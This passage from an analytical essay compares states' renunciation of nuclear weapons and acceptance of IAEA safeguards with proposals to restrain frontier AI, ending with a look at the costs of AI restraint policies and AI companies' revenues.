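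The strongest pressure was the threat, reported in *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb*, that the United States would end the alliance if South Korea persisted. According to a CIA report described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, the French negotiations ended in January 1976 and South Korea suspended the weapons programme that December, though some related work continued. South Korea kept its American protection, but without the certainty Park had wanted. In 1977 President Carter set out to withdraw all American ground combat troops, and did not shelve the plan until 1979.

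How much security Park gave up depends partly on why he wanted the bomb. According to the Nautilus Institute's account, his reasons were mostly political and symbolic, which would make the military loss small. If Jang is right that Park feared abandonment, he gave up something he valued highly and accepted an American promise he did not trust. The timing of the project supports Jang's explanation, although Park could have wanted the bomb for both reasons.

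Taiwan received a worse bargain. A CIA estimate directly linked the founding of the institute where Taiwan began its weapons work to China's 1964 nuclear test, according to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History*. In September 1976, after IAEA inspectors had found suspicious activity, Taiwan's leader Chiang Ching-kuo promised the United States that Taiwan would not reprocess spent fuel. The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016) describes how the United States tried to check that he kept his word. Little more than two years after his promise, the United States recognised the government in Beijing and gave notice that it was ending its defence treaty with Taiwan. A 1979 American law provides for arms sales to the island but does not commit the United States to fight for it.

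Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, finds that Taiwan resisted American pressure despite its dependence and kept Washington unsure whether it had stopped its nuclear programme, which it had not. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior engineer in the programme and a CIA informant, defected to the United States. By March Taiwan had halted construction of a secret plant that could have produced plutonium, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1988). Fear of losing trade, which Solingen stresses, may have helped make the American demands effective. But Taiwan still faced the enemy that had led it to want a bomb, and now had a weaker promise of help.

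### How states turned back

Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, look for general patterns in such decisions. Their multistate model treats progress toward a bomb as reversible and estimates what makes a state more likely to begin pursuing a weapon, acquire one, or give up the effort.

They find that nuclear latency, the technical ability to make bomb material, makes a state more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons, but also more likely to abandon a programme. They argue that a state with the technology can restart more easily later, so it gives up less by stopping. They also find that the NPT and the institutions around it discourage states from starting a programme, but make states that already have one less likely to stop. One possible reason is that governments willing to defy the treaty are unusually determined. These findings are patterns across countries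 and cannot by themselves show why any one country stopped.

The finding on latency suggests that some states lost little security by renouncing nuclear weapons because they kept a way to obtain them if their protector left. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes how Argentina, Taiwan, Germany and others used their ability to build a bomb to discourage threats or gain influence. A Yugoslav general once stated this strategy openly, saying that whether his country had to build a bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". According to South Korean sources cited by Burr, South Korea could make a testable device in six to nine months.

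*Theory of Nuclear Reversal* argues that outside powers need both rewards and penalties, backed by the possibility of military force, to make a state abandon a nuclear weapons programme. South Korea fits the claim about rewards and penalties well, since the United States offered continued protection and civilian nuclear cooperation while threatening to end the alliance. Brazil and Argentina fit less well, because much of the change was in their relationship with each other.

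### When the price came later

Ukraine is the most important case for the view that renunciation made states less secure. In 1991 it had about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads on its soil, the world's third-largest arsenal, as well as shorter-range weapons that went back to Russia the following year. Russia was both its largest neighbour and the most likely threat. The United States and Russia pressed Ukraine to give up the warheads, and made good relations and much of the aid it needed conditional on its doing so. In return Ukraine received fuel for its power reactors, relief from some of its debts to Russia and American money for dismantling missiles.

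Ukraine also received the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to seek help from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. None promised to fight for Ukraine. American negotiators deliberately called the commitments "assurances" rather than "guarantees", the word they used for the commitment to NATO allies. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

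John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because it could not defend itself against Russia with conventional forces and no Western state would guarantee its security. Events since then have made his argument look far stronger than most officials thought it was. Bill Clinton said in 2023 that he felt a personal stake in Ukraine's fate because he had urged it to give up its nuclear weapons when he was president, and that Ukrainians did not believe Russia would have invaded if they had kept them.

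Ukraine never had a working deterrent to give up. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine had no plant for making or replacing warheads. It had missile factories and many skilled engineers, so it might eventually have gained control of the weapons. Until then it would have been poor, isolated and at odds with both Washington and Moscow, and Russia might have attacked to stop it. Ukraine therefore gave up a chance at a deterrent, which might have prevented the later invasions or brought on an earlier one. According to War on the Rocks, nuclear deterrence has probably constrained both Russia and the United States during the war, though luck has also played a part.

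Libya gave up less. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to hand over equipment for enriching uranium, much of it still in boxes, along with a bomb design he had bought from a Pakistani smuggling network. The United States lifted sanctions and restored relations, and foreign oil companies returned. In 2011 NATO aircraft supported the rebels who overthrew and killed him. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament had been a trick to prepare it for invasion. Libya was years from having a bomb in 2003 and might never have built one. A bomb would also have been of little use against a revolt that began at home. But NATO would probably have been more reluctant to intervene against a nuclear-armed ruler, and rulers give heavy weight to their own survival when making decisions like Gaddafi's.

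Governments can now consider these examples when deciding whether to rely on others. In South Korea, which faces a nuclear-armed North, a survey reported in The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) found that nearly 77 per cent of people wanted a national nuclear weapon. Geopolitical Monitor's *The Secret History of South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* puts support at 60 to 70 per cent and attributes it partly to fear that Donald Trump would withdraw American troops. The article found no sign that the government was considering a bomb. Supporters may also change their minds if a weapon would mean sanctions or the end of the alliance with the United States.

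German politicians have discussed a European deterrent for similar reasons, and a few officers and commentators have called for German nuclear weapons. In one survey, Germans were evenly split on whether the country needs its own weapons, but in others a majority was against. War on the Rocks acknowledges the appeal of deterring Russia without depending on Washington, but argues that a German bomb would take years to become credible, antagonise allies, and break both the NPT and the 1990 treaty that allowed Germany to reunify, in which it confirmed that it would have no nuclear weapons. France is also unlikely to share control of its own weapons.

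Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament in March 2025 that Poland should pursue modern capabilities, including those related to nuclear weapons, and welcomed French talk of extending protection to allies. Andrzej Duda, then president, asked the United States to station nuclear weapons in Poland. Neither request required Poland to build its own bomb. In all three countries, interest in nuclear weapons has risen with doubts about American protection, as one would expect if that protection had made restraint less dangerous.

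### States that found it cheap

The NPT's long list of members is weak evidence of what states will do when restraint would badly harm their security, because the states that expected to lose most are largely missing from it. Israel had hostile neighbours and no formal ally. India had lost a border war to China two years before China's first nuclear test. Pakistan lost its eastern half in a war with India in 1971, and its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, believed that no conventional weapon could make up for India's advantage. All three built the bomb instead of joining. A researcher who studies only the states that renounced will find that the loss of security was usually bearable, partly because states that thought renunciation too dangerous kept their nuclear options.

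The United States was an ally of both Pakistan and South Korea, but it had less protection to withdraw from Pakistan, which it had given no nuclear guarantee. It was also less willing to make Pakistan choose between the alliance and nuclear weapons. It cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment work, but restored it in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. By the time the United States cut most aid again in 1990, Pakistan had the means to make a weapon.

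This selection problem supports the premise that most of the treaty's members gave up little by renouncing nuclear weapons. It also makes their restraint weaker evidence of what states would do if they had to give up a lot. The exceptions are South Korea and Taiwan, which had serious reasons to want a weapon and stopped anyway. The United States ensured that they would lose less by stopping than by building one, so their small loss was partly the result of policy. This approach could work only on a state that depended on the United States for its safety.

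### The powers that kept the bomb

AI restraint would require agreement from the leading powers, and no leading nuclear power has renounced the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, instead agreed to limit their weapons. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* notes that little systematic work exists on what might lead an armed state to give up its arsenal, even though almost every government claims to want disarmament.

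| Agreement | Main limit | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty (1972) | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers and restricted missile defences | The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules | Expired in 2009 |
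| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Expired in February 2026 |

New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* lists START II and START III, which would have made deeper cuts, among the efforts that collapsed or that governments abandoned. Even so, the world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles instead of just limiting their number, and let each other's inspectors watch. But they kept other missiles and aircraft that could reach many of the same targets. These cuts removed surplus weapons, and both sides kept their deterrent because each could still destroy the other throughout.

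Russia suspended its part in New START's inspections and data exchanges in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe those limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. Trump at first called this a good idea, but when the treaty expired he declined to extend it and said experts should work on a better one. For the first time in decades, no treaty caps the two largest arsenals. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) reports that they held 90 per cent of the world's warheads in January 2025. Both countries could now add warheads to existing missiles faster than they could build new missiles.

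The NPT review conference that ended on 22 May 2026 offered no remedy. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, did not put the final draft to the members because he judged that they would not agree. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a major obstacle was a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that negotiators had dropped an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear facilities. Many other governments were more concerned that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Geo News adds that negotiators had also dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, and any expression of concern about North Korea's programme.

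Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) last agreed on a review conference's final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Viet called a third consecutive failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman draws the narrower lesson that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes. The treaty remains in force without an agreed text, and governments at the conference repeatedly expressed support for it. Six months later, however, Khotcholava still found members divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy (*The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, 2026).

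## How did states keep nuclear power while giving up the bomb?

About 30 countries run nuclear power reactors, which produce electricity for sale. The plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so the countries without nuclear weapons let international inspectors check how their uranium and plutonium are used. Civilian nuclear power is therefore the main counterexample to the claim that nuclear restraint was easy because nuclear technology earned nothing. States have accepted controls on a valuable technology, and the dispute is about how much they gave up by accepting them.

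### What governments expected

Reactors supply about 9 per cent of the world's electricity today, down from a peak of about 17 per cent in the 1990s. Governments in the 1950s and 1960s expected far more. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", though historians disagree about whether he meant the kind of reactor then under development. In 1962 the commission told President Kennedy that nuclear power could supply half of America's electricity by the end of the century, but it supplies about a fifth today.

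In May 1967, William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Japanese foreign minister, Takeo Miki, that nuclear power was already cheaper than conventional fuel in some places. He said Americans expected to get half their energy from it within a short time, according to a record of the conversation by a diplomat at the American embassy in Tokyo (Purnell 1967). Foster was trying to win over a country that imported more than 100 million tons of oil a year, so he had reason to be optimistic. But forecasts rose further after the 1973 oil crisis. The IAEA expected the world to have at least 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, about ten times the actual figure.

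These forecasts were wrong, but they were all governments had when deciding whether to accept inspection. West Germany and Japan joined the NPT believing they were putting a large part of their future energy supply under international control.

### From secrecy to a bargain

The United States at first tried to keep the technology to itself. A 1946 law barred the government from sharing even industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective safeguards existed. This secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949 or Britain from testing one in 1952.

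In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a different policy, Atoms for Peace, in a speech to the United Nations. Countries with uranium and fissile material would give some of it to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA, with the task of promoting nuclear energy and checking that nobody used its help for weapons. It never became the large fuel bank Eisenhower had described. Meanwhile the United States and the Soviet Union supplied research reactors and training to dozens of countries.

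Under this system, the recipient accepted controls on what it imported, but it could still build another plant with its own materials and keep inspectors out. Article III of the NPT closed that gap by requiring every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whether imported or produced domestically. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge.

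Article III also limits the inspectors by requiring safeguards to "avoid hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties" (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). American negotiators put this promise into their draft in April 1967. Most of the recent changes to the draft answered direct requests from West Germany, according to *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (Malin, 1967), a background paper for President Johnson's trip to Bonn that month.

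### The fears of West Germany and Japan

Industrial countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspection would put their companies at a disadvantage. The five nuclear-armed states would not have to accept it, so their companies would avoid the expense and keep their designs private. Von Baeckmann's *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* (1988) lists the main complaints as extra costs, industrial espionage and the loss of confidential contract details.

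A once-secret history of the negotiations, released by the U.S. State Department (2018), shows how specific these complaints were. Japanese industry disliked the IAEA's existing rules and feared that the Soviet Union would use the treaty to demand inspection of every facility. Japan's ambassador argued that inspectors needed only to follow the flow of nuclear material. When American experts visited in November 1967, Japanese officials told them that an obstacle to research and development would be "completely unbearable". The officials also asked whether the treaty would ban fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume. The Americans assured them it would not.

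West Germany belonged to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which already ran its own inspections. Bonn also feared that direct IAEA inspection would weaken Euratom and expose German plants to spies. Italian officials added that France, a nuclear-armed state that did not intend to sign the treaty, might escape controls altogether and draw nuclear investment away from its neighbours. An American official doubted that investors would behave that way.

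The Soviet Union refused to have inspectors on its territory, which ruled out the simplest answer, inspecting everyone equally. In September 1967 Canada said it would reconsider its objection to unequal treatment if the United States and Britain publicly agreed to accept inspection of their own peaceful activities. On 2 December President Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later.

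Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, called Johnson's offer "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". Japan welcomed it too but still wanted a review of the safeguards rules. Negotiators let Euratom's members reach an agreement with the IAEA as a group, so that the agency could check Euratom's findings without repeating all its work. After the treaty took effect in 1970, a committee of governments drafted a standard safeguards agreement, which confined routine inspections to agreed strategic points and required the agency to protect commercial secrets. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

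The offers had generous terms but led to relatively little inspection. In 1986, according to von Baeckmann, IAEA inspectors spent about 900 working days in nuclear-armed states and about 7,400 in other countries. In the United States they visited one fuel factory and two power reactors. A nuclear-armed state could also withdraw material from inspection at any time by giving notice. Von Baeckmann nevertheless thinks the offers did much to persuade other countries to accept safeguards. He advised the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, so he was not a neutral observer, but Brandt's reaction at the time supports his view. All five nuclear-armed members now have such agreements, according to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR.

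It is unclear how much commercial fears influenced West Germany's position. Malin believed that all of its difficulties with the treaty came from one "unspoken consideration", which was that it did not want to give up access to nuclear weapons for ever while the Soviet Union opposed German reunification. If he was right, complaints about espionage were partly a respectable way to object to giving up the bomb, and meeting them showed less than it seems to about what states gave up by accepting inspection. Japan is better evidence, because it had already put its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards voluntarily and its objections were mostly about research, fuel supply and equal treatment, as one would expect from a government that cared about the industry.

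### How inspectors check

Safeguards resemble an audit. The state first declares what nuclear material it has and where, and gives the IAEA the designs of its nuclear facilities. Operators measure material as it arrives, moves through the plant and leaves, and the state reports these figures to the agency. At intervals the operator takes stock, and the agency compares the result with the books:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

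Every measurement has some error, so an exact match between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material would be suspicious. Inspectors must decide whether a difference is larger than ordinary error would produce. They judge it against the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also aims to detect a missing significant quantity quickly, and allows less time for material that is closer to usable in a weapon.

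| Material | Significant quantity | Target time for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium inside used fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Inspectors then visit to check the figures. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, take samples for laboratory analysis and compare the operator's records with the state's reports. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements around it. These checks work well at an ordinary power reactor because the fuel comes in large, numbered assemblies that are easy to count.

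Accounting for nuclear material is harder in a plant that handles liquids and powders. A large reprocessing plant might separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. A 1 per cent measurement error would come to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors reduce the problem by taking stock more often and watching the plant directly, but they could not establish from accounting alone that nobody had taken enough for a bomb.

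According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, 182 states without nuclear weapons had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force in May 2023. These agreements are designed to catch a state diverting nuclear material it has declared. More than 140 countries have also brought into force an Additional Protocol, which the IAEA introduced in 1997 and which makes it easier to find material and plants that a state has kept secret. Under the protocol, countries must also report uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

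All this costs little compared with the value of the electricity the industry produces. The IAEA spends roughly €160 million a year from its regular budget on verification, plus some voluntary contributions. At an illustrative price of €50 per megawatt-hour, the world's reactors produce electricity worth about €130 billion a year. Most of that comes from nuclear-armed states, which receive little inspection. Other states produce perhaps €37 billion worth, and the agency's verification budget is less than half of one per cent of that. This leaves out what companies and national authorities spend on measuring, reporting and hosting inspectors, but even if those costs were several times the agency's budget, they would take only a small share of the revenue. The fear of a crippling economic burden was reasonable in 1967, but it turned out to be wrong.

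### The plants that serve both purposes

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that nuclear technology was easier to control than AI because it has a sharp line between civilian and military use. They say that power stations can run without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium, and that neither process has a peaceful purpose.

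They are right about power stations. An ordinary reactor uses uranium containing 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, which its owner can buy abroad, and the plutonium it makes stays locked inside intensely radioactive used fuel. But the processes themselves do have peaceful uses, contrary to their claim. France separates plutonium and puts it into fresh reactor fuel. Some research reactors have run on highly enriched uranium, and American and British submarines run on it too. The machines that make low-enriched reactor fuel can also make bomb material if their operator connects them differently or passes the uranium through them again.

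Much of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is done by the time it is fit for a power station. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is useless for a bomb. Ignoring losses, a plant needs about 140 kilograms of natural uranium to obtain one kilogram of uranium-235. Enriching it to 4 per cent, enough for a power station, removes most of the uranium-238 and leaves 25 kilograms. Enriching it further to 90 per cent, the usual level for weapons, leaves little more than one kilogram. More than half the effort goes into reaching 4 per cent, about nine-tenths into reaching 20 per cent, and nearly all of it into reaching 60 per cent. A country with a large commercial enrichment plant is therefore months or weeks away from bomb material, even if it has no intention of making any.

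India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran on heavy water from the United States. Both countries had provided these on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India separated the plutonium from the reactor's fuel in its own plant, and denied breaking its word because it called the explosion peaceful. According to the U.S. State Department, Vikram Sarabhai, who led India's Atomic Energy Commission, told the American ambassador in 1968 that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would deprive India of the full use of nuclear technology while leaving the nuclear powers free to build up their forces. He also said that India did not intend to make nuclear weapons.

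The main exporters responded by agreeing common rules. Seven of them met in London in 1975, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published guidelines in 1978. NonPro Archive's *Page 46 from FCO 66751* (2023) summarises an American proposal for common export policies, taken from a British government file. Buyers would have to explicitly rule out nuclear explosions and accept IAEA safeguards. The proposal dealt separately with sales of weapons-grade material and of enrichment and reprocessing equipment. Under the published guidelines, exporters were expected to show restraint over such sales.

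Many developing countries saw the new rules as a retreat from Article IV, which had promised them the fullest possible exchange of technology. Exporters would still sell reactors and fuel but had become reluctant to sell the plants that make the fuel. India suffered more. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with it in 1976, and exclusion from most of the uranium market eventually left Indian reactors running far below capacity, but India still kept its weapons option.

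### Cheating by treaty members

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and inspectors visiting its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha found the declared material where it should have been. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given wider powers by the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that the regular inspectors had never entered. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also begun a rushed plan to take highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel and use it in a bomb before the inspectors could react.

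Officials had known about this weakness from the start. In December 1967 Philip Farley, a deputy assistant secretary of state, proposed replacing Article III with a general statement supporting safeguards, because inspecting declared facilities gave only "marginal additional assurance" and would not catch a determined cheat. The arms control agency replied that countries needed some way to reassure their rivals, since suspicion was itself a reason to build weapons. Iraq later proved Farley right about secret plants, and the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol. But abandoning inspections, as he suggested, would have made cheating even easier.

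Inspectors found signs that North Korea was hiding plutonium, but inspections did not stop it from building a bomb. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. It then declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Laboratory analysis showed that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it admitted. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that appeared to contain nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal that June and accepted the 1994 freeze, but expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. While still a member, it had learned to handle plutonium using a reactor it described as peaceful.

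### Iran

Iran's dispute with Western governments is over enrichment. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared plant at Natanz. Iran said that Article IV gave it the right to make its own reactor fuel. Western governments answered that the article protects only peaceful activities, and that Iran had hidden too much to be trusted. The treaty doesn't mention enrichment, so each side could claim that the text supported it.

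A 2015 agreement between Iran and six major powers tried to limit enrichment without ending it. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and accept close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran gradually broke the limits and began enriching to 60 per cent in 2021, a level of no use to its one working nuclear power station, at Bushehr. The station runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* (2026).

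Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA had made near-daily inspections before the bombing, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Iran then kept inspectors away from the damaged sites. Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025) reported that the agency had lost track of the uranium, though it could still visit some undamaged facilities. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli attacks, and the nuclear sites were hit again.

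In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the location of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, or of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. The more enriched uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities, which is why the agency estimates that it could supply up to ten bombs if enriched further. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reports that the agency told its members it could not rule out diversion. Its board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. JNS adds that Iran told inspectors about an enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the 2025 war, but they have never seen it and do not know exactly where it is.

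This does not prove that Iran is building a bomb. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council on 28 October that his staff had seen no sign of repairs at the damaged facilities since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could return to the damaged sites only once the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions were met. He suggested that the agency wanted access to find out how well American weapons had worked.

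In the 1960s West German and Japanese companies feared that inspectors would steal industrial designs. Iran claims that inspectors can help an enemy choose targets. Von Baeckmann wrote in 1988 that espionage might help a military attacker as well as a commercial competitor. The Business Times reports that Iran accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. Iran also complained that an American reward of $20 million for information about its nuclear work could tempt inspectors to spy. Although Iran has an obvious interest in making inspection look dangerous, a government that expects an attack does take a risk by showing outsiders where its material is, and a promise of commercial confidentiality does not remove that risk.

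### Giving up enrichment

A few countries have gone further than the treaty requires and renounced the plants that could make bomb material. The United Arab Emirates banned enrichment and reprocessing on its territory by law in 2009 and made the same commitment in an agreement with the United States. It then bought four reactors from South Korea, which now generate about a quarter of its electricity. The agreement with the United States allows it to ask for new terms if another country in the Middle East gets better ones.

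This was a real concession, because Article IV would have allowed the Emirates to enrich uranium under inspection. But it cost them little money. A large reactor needs enrichment services worth about $30 million a year at recent prices, while its electricity might sell for $400 million. Buying those services abroad is usually cheaper than building a plant for a handful of reactors. The Emirates did lose protection against a supplier cutting them off, and the ability to move towards a bomb later. But buyers have several suppliers, and the IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose supply breaks down for political reasons.

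South Korea gave up more. In a joint declaration with North Korea in 1992, it agreed to have neither enrichment nor reprocessing plants, although it was building one of the world's largest reactor fleets. North Korea broke the declaration, but South Korea has still not built such plants, partly because its nuclear agreement with the United States restricts them. It has long complained about depending on foreign fuel and running out of room for used fuel, and in November 2025 the United States agreed to support steps towards civilian enrichment and reprocessing there.

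Japan refused to give up reprocessing. In 1977 President Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and pressed other countries to do the same. Japan had just finished a reprocessing plant at Tokai and needed American consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel there. Its government expected plutonium and breeder reactors to end the country's dependence on imported energy, and insisted on going ahead. After months of argument, Carter allowed the plant to process up to 99 tonnes of used fuel over two years, and a later agreement gave Japan long-term permission. West Germany also went through with a 1975 deal to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology, despite American objections.

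Japan's hopes for plutonium came to little. Its main breeder reactor, Monju, rarely ran and closed in 2016, and the country now owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. Carter may have been asking Japan to give up something of little value, but in 1977 Japan believed plutonium was valuable and acted on that belief.

### Two ways to read the record

Supporters of the nuclear precedent can point out that governments let inspectors into an industry they expected to power their economies. Private companies opened plants containing trade secrets to foreign officials, even though their competitors in nuclear-armed countries faced much lighter checks. The arrangement has lasted for half a century in most of the world. If commercial value made states unwilling to accept controls, the arrangement should have been very hard to achieve. Instead, negotiators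 identified what the companies feared and changed the rules until those fears were manageable.

A defender of the objection would reply that accepting inspections is much easier than giving up a business. Japan could build as many reactors as it liked, sell the electricity and develop better designs. The treaty took away the bomb, which Japan had little wish for and which would have earned it nothing. Governments usually resisted when the demands extended to something they valued in its own right, such as Japan's plutonium programme or Iran's enrichment. The Emirates agreed to go without enrichment because they could buy enrichment services elsewhere.

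The objection is more persuasive when a proposal would require states to stop developing a valuable technology. Civilian nuclear power offers no large-scale example of states accepting such a requirement. Germany later closed its own reactors, but no treaty obliged it to. The nuclear record is encouraging for proposals that would let states keep most of the benefits and submit to inspection. It is more encouraging than the small share of electricity that reactors now supply would suggest, because governments accepted inspection when they expected much more from nuclear power.

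The bargain also depended on the fact that a country can have nuclear electricity without the plants that make bomb material, because someone else can make the fuel and ship it. Most states gave up little by agreeing not to make the fuel themselves, since they could buy it.

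## What would forgoing frontier AI cost, and who would bear it?

Countries that accepted nuclear safeguards kept their reactors and gave up a weapon that most of them did not want. An agreement on AI might also leave most of the technology in use, or it might remove nearly all of it. At least four different policies are called restraint, and some would require giving up much more than others.

| Policy | What people could still use | What they would lose |
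|---|---|---|
| Ending AI use | Nothing built on general AI systems | Today's benefits and all later ones |
| Freezing capability | Today's systems, in any new ways they can find | Whatever better systems would add |
| Slowing progress | Each new generation, some years late | The benefits of those years |
| Banning only superintelligence | Systems up to roughly the level of human experts | Whatever only superintelligence could provide |

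Few advocates of restraint want to end AI use. Under a freeze, businesses could keep finding uses for existing systems, which usually takes years with a new technology. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that AI frozen at today's level would still change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did, according to a summary of an interview with him (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). A freeze would probably hurt developers more than customers, because competitors would catch up with the leaders and push prices down.

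The losses from banning only superintelligence depend on how close it is. If it is decades away, the world would lose almost nothing until then. If it is a few years away, as the AI Futures Project expects, a ban would mean forgoing the largest gains anyone has forecast, while also avoiding the largest dangers.

### What AI earns today

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported about $17 billion. At that rate the two companies would take in $108 billion a year, not far below the $119 billion that nuclear-armed states spent on their weapons in 2025. Taxpayers funded the weapons, whereas AI customers pay because they expect to gain.

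OpenAI's figure comes from an unnamed person who described a call with investors, and the company has published no audited accounts. Because it is preparing to go public, Anthropic has disclosed more in a prospectus, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. However, companies normally publish half-year and quarterly figures before they are audited. The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The total of $108 billion is therefore rough.

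Despite this revenue, OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter and Anthropic had one of $567 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic's net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, but Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) attributes most of it to a rise in the value of bonds that convert into the company's shares. That part is an accounting loss and is weak evidence about whether selling AI is profitable.

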